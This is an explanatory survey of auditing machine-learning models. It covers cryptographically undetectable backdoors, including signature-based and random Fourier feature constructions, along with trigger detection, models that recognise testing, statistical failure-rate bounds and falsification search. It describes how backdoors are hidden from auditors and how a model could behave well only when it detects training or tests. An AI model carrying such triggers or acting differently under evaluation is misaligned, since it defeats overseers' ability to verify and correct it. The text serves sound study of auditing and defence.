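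The company uses a digital signature scheme, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The owner of a secret signing key can use it to compute a string of digits, called a signature, for any message. Anyone with the matching verification key, which can be public, can check whether the signature belongs to the message. Producing a valid signature without the signing key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

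The company first trains an honest classifier, then adds a signature check. The check treats most of the application as the message and some unimportant digits as the signature. The system returns the company's preferred answer if the signature is valid and the honest classifier's answer otherwise.

The clean and altered classifiers differ only on applications with a valid signature. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ, so any efficient method of finding one, including an adaptive method, would break the signature scheme. If only one string of digits in 2<sup>128</sup> passed the check, random guessing would need about 10<sup>39</sup> queries for a 95% chance of success. The result holds even if the auditor has the verification key, because being able to check signatures doesn't help with forging them.

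The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change it at all. A bank therefore could not remove the backdoor with such training, although it might well become suspicious of a network whose weights never change.

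The backdoor becomes easier to detect once customers use it. An investigator who obtained one "cleaned" application could submit it, change a digit of the signature, submit it again and see the decision change. That would expose the backdoor, but it wouldn't help the investigator construct a trigger for anyone else's application.

Ordinary accuracy tests still work on the backdoored classifier. An honest applicant has practically no chance of typing a valid signature by accident, so the altered classifier fails on honest applicants as often as the clean one does, and a random sample still measures that rate correctly. But the auditor can no longer certify a claim about all inputs, such as "no small change to the requested amount turns a rejection into an approval".

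### Opening the model does not always help

For the signature backdoor, this is partly due to black-box access. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the verification step is explicit in the model's weights and easy to discover by inspection. Someone who inspected the weights would know that the model had been altered, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

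Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that the weights don't reveal. Their main example uses a training method called random Fourier features, which works in two stages. The first stage draws a set of random vectors g<sub>i</sub> and random shifts b<sub>i</sub>, and never adjusts them. For an input x, each vector gives one feature,

cos(2π(⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ + b<sub>i</sub>)),

where ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ is the sum of the input's numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding number in g<sub>i</sub>. The second stage learns a weight for each feature. The classifier approves if the weighted sum of the features is positive and rejects if it is negative.

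A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the g<sub>i</sub> so that ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, k⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips the sign of every feature because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). The weighted sum changes sign too, so a rejection becomes an approval. Adding k changes only a few of the input's numbers. The rest of the training is honest, including the data and the second stage.

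To detect this backdoor, someone who has all the weights and the training data still has to distinguish the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that doing so efficiently would solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also rely on lattice problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Anyone with the weights can simulate any query, so if white-box access isn't enough to detect the backdoor, black-box access isn't either.

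Srivastava has a more hopeful result about white-box access. Suppose an auditor has a probe, a procedure that reads the model's internals and recognises the triggered state better than chance. The auditor can then estimate the deployment failure rate from a number of samples that doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing. But the theorem assumes that the auditor already has the probe and can get samples from deployment. With the random-features backdoor, the auditor wouldn't know from inspecting the weights that there was something to probe for.

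The white-box construction also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after "cleaning" can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then flip any decision. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness, which is that an outsider who doesn't know k can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as k. An auditor of such a model could therefore show that small changes flip its decisions, but couldn't show that anybody had tampered with it. The first finding may be enough for a bank deciding whether to use the model.

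*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proofs cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what an untouched model should look like. Pre-trained models have no such simple description, so the proofs don't apply to them.

The construction is easy to build, so a dishonest trainer wouldn't need unusual skills. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two ordinary Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. They compared the weights and behaviour of clean and backdoored models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. However, most of these tests used an approximate method of drawing the doctored vectors, and the team didn't try to reproduce the link to lattice problems.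 Standard statistical tests could also miss a difference that a purpose-built attack would find, so the case for undetectability still rests on the 2022 proof.

### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks, using a different kind of backdoor. The first layer compresses n input numbers into a smaller number p, using a random matrix that training does not change. The dishonest trainer picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the matrix so that its entries, weighted by z, sum to almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every number in it but hardly affects the first layer's output. The company could therefore alter every field of an approved application and barely change its score.

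This backdoor is harder to detect than the 2022 one. Even an auditor with the weights and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether the trainer planted z. The advantage is roughly √(p/n) when n is much larger than p. Finding a pair of inputs that collide as closely, without knowing z, is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. In a small test with n = 100 and p = 10, the planted list produced a first-layer output of size 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the smallest that any of three search algorithms found was 0.03.

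The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer is random and frozen, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The authors trained a demonstration network on small pictures of clothing, compressing 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For that shape √(p/n) is about 0.57, so the guarantee establishes little about this network, and the authors leave the exact figure to future work.

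Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers. One is proven secure against efficient auditors, while the other is supported by experiments with known defences. Earlier work covered arbitrary neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two versions with the same behaviour. This method is still far too slow for practical use, and it requires even honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which no normal training run would produce.

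### When a trigger can be recognised

In all these results, the auditor must decide whether a model contains a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and must judge whether that input is the trigger.

The setup is a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an honest model, and then a trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary distribution of inputs. The attacker alters the model so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The trigger is random because, if the attacker could choose it, the defender could not tell which version was the original. For example, a model that rejects one odd applicant might be an altered version of a model that approves them, or the other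 way round.

If the trigger is random, the defender can use the model's own answers to detect an application that carries it. The defender draws a sample of applicants, records the model's decisions on them, and fits a new model from the same hypothesis class to those decisions. The new model then predicts the decision on the suspect application. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the application if most of the predictions disagree with the actual decision. For ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 applicants. Such a sample has less than a one-in-five chance of including any altered input, so most of the new models learn the unaltered behaviour.

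The method works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension from the results on PAC verification. Christiano and colleagues give the defender the full model, but the method uses only the model's outputs, so a black-box auditor who knew the hypothesis class and the distribution of applicants could also run it.

However, fitting the new models can take exponentially long unless an efficient algorithm can learn the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do much better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

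Some classes of model are easier to defend if the defender can look inside. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that depends on 20 questions applies to only about one input in a million, so the defender can be suspicious of any input that takes unusually many questions to classify. A black-box auditor can't use this method because they can't count the questions.

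*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some tasks a user can remove a backdoor without finding it.

### Models that nobody sabotaged

The cryptographic results depend on unproven assumptions. Secure digital signatures, for example, can exist only if one-way functions do. The white-box results need more specific assumptions, mostly that certain lattice problems are hard. An efficient algorithm for those problems would undermine these results but leave other kinds of signature schemes intact. Apart from the trapdoor construction, the statistical bounds need no such assumptions, but they concern the worst model in a class that Srivastava designed to be hard to test. He states that they do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden triggers.

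For an ordinary model, the absence of a malicious trainer matters more than the assumptions. Nothing about training on loan records would lead a model to learn a signature check. If it did learn one, nobody would hold the signing key, and no applicant would ever set it off. Honest networks of the type Bogdanov and colleagues study do contain pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs, but no efficient algorithm can find these pairs, whether a customer or an auditor runs it.

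An auditor of an honest model should worry about faults that occur often in deployment but not in testing. Such faults usually have some pattern, like the employer code, that an auditor may be able to guess or learn from the lender's records. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out, but the auditor may not think of the right pattern.

A model that can detect testing is a harder case, because its trigger is whatever distinguishes real use from a test, and real users supply that without knowing any secret. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that finite testing can't identify which of two policies such a model follows if the policies agree on every tested input and diverge elsewhere. This result follows largely from its assumption, and the paper presents it as a conditional limit. If the auditor's test inputs looked exactly like real use, the model would have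 no cue to tell them apart.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the same worry about models that learn to cooperate only when they detect signs of training. They regard their own game as an imperfect analogy, because the trigger in such a model would emerge from the training data and the network's design rather than from a random draw. They are also wary of defences that fit new models to the old one's answers, since a similar learning process produced the problem. They suggest that access to the whole training process might give a defender enough information to find the trigger, but an outside auditor with only queries doesn't have that access. None of these theorems establishes how often ordinary training produces a trigger that is common in use and absent from tests, which is an empirical question.

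## Bounding a failure rate by random sampling

An auditor can put an upper limit on how often a fixed model fails on a given distribution by testing it on inputs drawn at random from that distribution, even if the model contains a hidden trigger.

### The rule of three

Suppose the loan classifier fails on a fraction p of the lender's applicants. The chance that it fails on none of n applicants drawn independently at random is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1%, the chance of no failures among 299 applicants is just under 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in such a sample can conclude that either the failure rate is below 1% or the sample was unusually lucky.

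To get a limit for any n, the auditor sets (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

Taking logarithms of the original equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier limit of 0.6% for 500 clean tests.

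Medical researchers use the rule when no cases of a side effect occur in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of why observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

The table gives the number of tests an auditor needs to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. The time listed is for the clean tests.

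| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Time at 100 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | 11 months |

At one cent per query, the clean tests in the last row would cost $30 million. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more queries, while lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many.

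The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular model. For any model, the sample has at most a 5% chance of producing a limit below the true failure rate. This doesn't mean that 95% of the models that pass are good. If an auditor ran 299 tests on each of 1,000 models, and all of the models were bad, with a 1% failure rate, about 50 would still pass every test.

### Exact intervals when some tests fail

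If the classifier fails on some of the sampled applicants, the auditor can calculate which failure rates are compatible with the count. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. For k failures in n tests, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%. Five failures among 500 applicants give an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%.

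GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the one-sided version to decide whether to accept machine controllers that a vendor supplies as black boxes. They compute the upper limit as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure formula. They ran each controller 10,000 times in simulation and accepted it only if the upper limit was at most 5%. One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of runs, but its upper limit was 5.1%, so they rejected it.

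The more familiar "plus or minus" intervals rely on a normal approximation that fails for rare events. After 500 tests with no failures, it gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero. Exact intervals avoid this, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for rare harms their lower end is usually zero unless the sample is extremely large, so they often can't show that the model fails at all.

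An auditor who makes several claims at once has more chances to be wrong. To be 95% confident about 20 groups of applicants together, the auditor can allow each group an error chance of 5%/20, or 0.25%. Each group then needs about 6/p clean tests instead of 3/p. Statisticians call this adjustment the Bonferroni correction, and GS and colleagues use it for the nine noise settings under which they test each controller.

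The guarantee also weakens if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out a 1% failure rate and plans to stop after 299 clean tests. One test fails, so the auditor continues to 473, where a single failure is still acceptable. Either rule alone, chosen in advance, would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% less than 5% of the time, but switching between them this way raises that chance to 7.6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a limit that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. It bounds the combined probability of all the kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in testing, which is useful when an auditor keeps finding new kinds.

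### What existing safety tests can certify

Most public safety benchmarks for language models are small enough for these calculations to matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight test suites of at most 2,100 prompts each could establish, using only their size and an assumed rate of harmful answers.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur also calculated the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers in the test. At a true rate of 0.1%, this probability is 59.4% on AdvBench, 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12.2% on even the largest suite. Reducing it to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

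The suites do much better with common harms. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough for the 5% standard, and seven of the eight suites have that many. For this reason, Kaur objects to dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. But the developers of these suites chose or wrote the prompts rather than drawing them at random from a population of users, so the 0.57% applies at best to an imagined supply of similar prompts. Some of the suites don't measure harmful answers. One checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

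### Why safe and unsafe models must respond differently

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate to measure how strongly a clean result favours one over the other, which a confidence limit doesn't show. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times more likely if the harm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same run is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%, so someone who started with even odds between those two rates would end up 57% confident in the lower one.

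The same comparison works for a skilled tester who keeps adjusting prompts to obtain a harmful answer. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the tester succeeds against an unsafe model, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability of success against an acceptable one. If n separate attempts all fail, this result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

[(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>.

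If the tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to reduce the odds as much. If the tester succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt provides no evidence, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

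An auditor can estimate q<sub>1</sub> by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder, because the auditor needs a model known to be acceptable. An attempt counts as one trial even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the tester chose each prompt based on the earlier answers. To get a second trial, a different tester has to start from the beginning. This works with black-box access, but a model that recognises the test may respond differently from the reference model, and the result is then weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

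### Sampling more often where failures are common

Ordinary random sampling spends most of its queries on inputs that the model handles well. Importance sampling draws more inputs from the areas where failures are likely, then corrects for having done so. If P(z) is the probability of input z in the distribution of interest and Q(z) is its probability under the auditor's sampling scheme, the estimated failure rate is

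(1/n) Σ f(z<sub>i</sub>) P(z<sub>i</sub>)/Q(z<sub>i</sub>),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less if the auditor made that input artificially common. The estimate is right on average as long as every input that can fail has some chance of selection.

Suppose 1% of the lender's applicants are seasonal workers. The classifier fails on 1% of them and on one in a million other applicants, so its overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. A plain sample of 10,000 applicants would contain about one failure. If the auditor instead makes half the sample seasonal workers, the sample will contain about 50 failures. Each is weighted by seasonal workers' share of applicants divided by their share of the sample, which is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of about 1 in 10,000. A plain sample would need about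 500,000 applicants to contain 50 failures.

However, the guarantee doesn't improve in the same way. The 5,000 applicants who were not seasonal workers produced no failures, so the rule of three only limits their failure rate to 0.06%, six times the estimated overall rate. If the auditor assumes nothing about where the failures are, the worst-case limit is no better than a plain sample's.

To get a better limit, the auditor would have to prove that the rest of the inputs are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary programs. In its example, inputs of 50 or more make up only 0.57% of use. An automatic solver proves from the program's source code that all smaller inputs are safe, so the method samples only the larger ones, where each test is 176 times more informative. A black-box auditor can't use this method because the solver needs source code.

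An auditor who doesn't know where the failures are can learn a sampling scheme with the cross-entropy method. The auditor starts with ordinary sampling, checks which features the failures share, and makes those features more common in the next round. Suppose the auditor tests 20,000 applicants and finds two failures, both seasonal workers. Two cases are weak evidence, so the auditor moves the share of seasonal workers in the sample only a tenth of the way from its current 1% to the 100% seen among the failures. The new share is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1%, or 10.9%, and the next 20,000 applicants should include about 22 failures. After several rounds, the auditor mixes in some of the original distribution, so that no group becomes too rare, and computes the weighted estimate.

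In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to school maths problems. They turned nine problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small language models and took a majority vote over several answers to each version.

The failures clustered strongly. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In most cases, plain sampling needed 1 to 17 times as many inputs as the cross-entropy method to produce an equally narrow interval. The largest ratio was 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per input. With four votes on the same template, the two methods needed almost the same number of inputs, because random mistakes obscured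 the pattern of failures.

On one template where all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, the estimated failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals against an almost exact value, computed from stored answers, and kept only settings in which the intervals contained that value about 99% of the time, a check that an auditor of a new model can't make. The method needs no access to the model beyond queries, but it requires inputs with adjustable parts, known correct answers and at least a few failures to learn from. If the first rounds contain no failures, the sampling scheme never changes.

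### Reaching a rare event in stages

An auditor who can score how bad each answer is can make progress before seeing a real failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then made small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the answer stayed above the length cutoff for that group. This gave them a new set of prompts from roughly the worst tenth, and they repeated the process with a higher cutoff.

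With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoff rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then to 2,243. Among the prompts that passed the third cutoff, 23.3% produced at least 6,000 tokens. Each stage had kept one tenth of the prompts, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries, while a plain sample of that size would have contained about one answer that long.

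This method works with queries alone, but the rate depends heavily on which prompts the auditor considers. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from random strings of tokens, using the vocabulary of another language model. Changing that model altered some estimates a hundredfold. They present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of what users will see. They checked the method against plain sampling in only four settings, where the estimates mostly agreed. A loan classifier that returns only "approve" or "reject" gives an auditor nothing to rank the answers by, so the auditor would need the underlying scores.

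### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model that refuses a harmful request may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that don't appear in testing. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate the largest elicitation probability among many more queries of the same kind.

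They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line aψ + b at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, a procedure they call the Gumbel-tail method. One query in n exceeds the score Q(n) for which log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, so

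Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The forecast probability is then e<sup>−e<sup>−Q(n)</sup></sup>.

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. For example, suppose the fitted line puts p at 10<sup>−6</sup> for the riskiest query in 100 and at 10<sup>−4</sup> for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so it is −2.67 at 10,000 queries (about 1 in 460) and −1.78 at 100,000 (about 1 in 60).

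Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another language model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a normal distribution.

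In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a specific harmful sentence and used the model's output probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write it. This takes one pass through the model but requires grey-box access. An auditor limited to queries has to ask the same question many times and count the harmful answers. Jones and colleagues also tested this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but a hundred answers will usually include no harmful ones if their probability is much below 1%. Queries alone are therefore enough only if the riskiest test queries already produce harmful answers fairly often, and the auditor can need more than a million answers.

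These forecasts aren't confidence limits, and they can fail on real data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that an answer starts with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the worst of 2,050 others.

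Schwarzer and Niekum note that the method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the tested queries and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one kind makes up 0.1% of use, a test of 100 queries will probably contain none of it, and the other queries may carry no information about it. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast, which a developer can do but an auditor with a finished model can't.

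### Amplifying a failure that training suppressed

When developers fine-tune a model to make a particular failure rarer, too few failures may remain to measure whether they succeeded. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the failure more common, then estimate the original rate from the higher one. Their method compares the model before and after fine-tuning.

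In their main example, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares passwords or similar secrets safely. A plain equality test counts as a failure, because the time it takes to run can leak information about the secret. Two thousand answers from either version usually contain no failures. The method estimates both failure rates in three steps:

1. At each token, the researchers calculate how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of every possible next token. They then push the probabilities in the opposite direction, past the original model, so that the failure becomes more common. A number α measures how far they go, with α = −1 for the fine-tuned model and α = 0 for the original.
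2. They generate answers at various values of α and measure how much the answers differ from the original model's. This lets them choose an α at which failures are common but the failure rate has not started to level off. Nobody has to judge these answers.
3. They generate about 1,000 answers at the chosen α and count the failures. The token probabilities of the failed answers also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so the researchers can extend a straight line back to the two real models.

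In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (about 12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the logarithm of the failure rate fell by 1.5 for each step of α, the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would fail at a rate of 12% × e<sup>−8.25</sup>, or about 3 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the directly counted rate, and the worst overestimate was five times the counted rate. They also tried importance sampling on the same answers. It worked well when failures took a single form, but its estimates were sometimes only a few percent of the true rate when the amplified model rarely produced the kinds of failure that mattered. All the tests used short coding tasks and one base model.

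Besides queries, this method requires the full next-token probabilities of both versions, which are normally available to a developer but not to an outside customer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) requires the same access. It uses importance sampling with a version of the model made less safe by changing its internal activations, and estimates harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt from 500 answers.

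### What breaks the guarantee

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Many test suites contain groups of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one prompt in a group correctly will probably handle the others too. Suppose 500 prompts come from 20 templates with 25 versions each. If all versions of a template always gave the same result, the suite would amount to 20 tests, and a run with no failures would bound the failure rate at 14%, not 0.6%.

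Real prompts are rarely that similar. Statisticians approximate the effective sample size by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 500 prompts count as about 147 independent ones, which gives a limit of 2% on the failure rate. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

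Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. In Kaur's example, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out the harm rate per answer, which is closer to what users would experience.

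The judge that labels outputs as failures can also be wrong. If it misses half of them, finding no failures in 520 prompts limits the true failure rate to about 1.1%, twice the apparent figure. If the judge misses one type of failure entirely, no number of tests will reveal it. False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good ones. In 100,000 answers, the judge will flag about 100 good answers and at most 10 bad ones. People then have to check the flagged answers, as well as a random sample of the others to find out how much the judge misses.

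Finally, the limit covers only the distribution the auditor sampled. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, which are rare among ordinary queries, but she knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

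A limit from the test can carry over to deployment if the auditor knows how different the two input distributions are. If no kind of input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can be at most five times as high, so a limit of 0.6% becomes 3%. In the earlier example, the lender's deal with one employer made applications from that company's staff 100,000 times as common, so the original limit is useless. Even a sample of the lender's current applications would leave out attackers, who choose inputs because the system fails on them, so a low failure rate among ordinary users puts no limit on how often an attacker succeeds.

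## Searching for failures

An auditor who worries about attackers, or about faults too rare to appear in a random sample, can choose the queries that seem most likely to cause a failure. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failure refutes the claim that the model always meets its specification. The auditor can no longer estimate a failure rate, but a few hundred queries may reveal a fault that random sampling would need millions to find.

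### Following near misses

A search needs a way to tell which of two acceptable answers came closer to a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the usual tool, a cost function whose value drops below a threshold exactly when the model breaks the specification. Suppose the lender's interface returns scores, the cutoff is 600, and the specification requires approval for everyone who meets the lender's published criteria. For an eligible applicant, the cost can be the score minus 600, so a negative cost means a failure.

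The auditor starts with an eligible applicant who scores 640 and tries small changes that keep the applicant eligible. Using ten percentage points more of the available credit lowers the score to 622, a credit history one year shorter lowers it to 633, and a different loan purpose has no effect. The auditor keeps the first change and repeats the process, which might lower the score to 609 and then to 597, where the model rejects the applicant even though they still meet every published criterion.

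This procedure gets stuck when no small change lowers the score further, even though a worse case exists elsewhere. Auditors therefore restart from other applicants, or sometimes accept a change that raises the score. Without the scores, they can't tell which changes to pursue until they find a first rejection.

For machines that act over time, testers can derive the cost function from the specification itself. One rule is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. At each moment, the tester subtracts 500 from the horizontal distance and 100 from the vertical distance and takes the larger result. The value for the whole flight, called its robustness, is the smallest value from any moment. Aircraft that pass 60 feet apart vertically get 200 if they are 700 feet apart horizontally, 20 at 520 feet, and −40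 at 450 feet, which is a violation. The survey warns that quantities with large values can dominate this measure, as horizontal distance does here, so testers often rescale them.

Each run of a realistic simulation can be slow. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) treats neural-network controllers as black boxes and aims to find a failure in as few runs as possible.

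Requests in ordinary language have no natural measure of distance, so a tester can describe a request by adjustable features, such as topic, politeness, slang and typing errors, and have a language model write it out. *STELLAR* (2026) applied search-based testing to a navigation assistant and sorted the failures into types. An engineer with seven years' experience of testing such systems judged all the types realistic, and earlier testing had missed two of them. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that an in-car assistant running on GPT-5 refused a request to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", probably because the word "kill" made the request look malicious.

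Once a search has found a request that is refused because it uses "kill" as slang, it can easily produce a hundred more like it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore looks for failure modes, meaning groups of failures with a common cause. One score it suggests counts the failures in each mode only up to a cap. With a cap of five, forty refusals caused by slang count as five, while two modes with four failures each count as eight in total.

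The number of failures found in each category also depends on which inputs the search tried. *CART* (2026), which adapts its attacks on language models to their earlier answers, reports the share of tests in each risk category. It warns that these shares show how the search divided its tests and don't estimate how common each problem is in real use.

### Finding the most likely failure

Some failures hardly matter because they almost never happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision will succeed against even the best self-driving car. They instead search for the most likely failure by maximizing p(x), the probability of a scenario x, over the scenarios that end in failure.

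For the loan classifier, the scenario is a single applicant. One search might find an eligible applicant with forty credit cards whom the classifier rejects, and another might find an eligible nurse, also rejected, who recently moved house. The second failure is more useful to the lender because applicants like the nurse are more common, but the auditor needs a model of the applicant population to rank the two. The section on random sampling covers the separate task of estimating the total probability of failure.

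Adaptive stress testing handles scenarios that unfold in steps. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give the example of a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away, while a pedestrian walks towards the road. The tester can't change the car's controller but can change what happens around it. The method has these parts:

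- The state of the simulation includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
- A disturbance is whatever the environment does in one time step. Here it consists of the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors.
- A probability model describes how likely each disturbance is. A steady walk is common, and a sudden leap into the road is rare.
- A learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, the car reacts, and the algorithm receives a reward. This repeats until a collision happens or time runs out.

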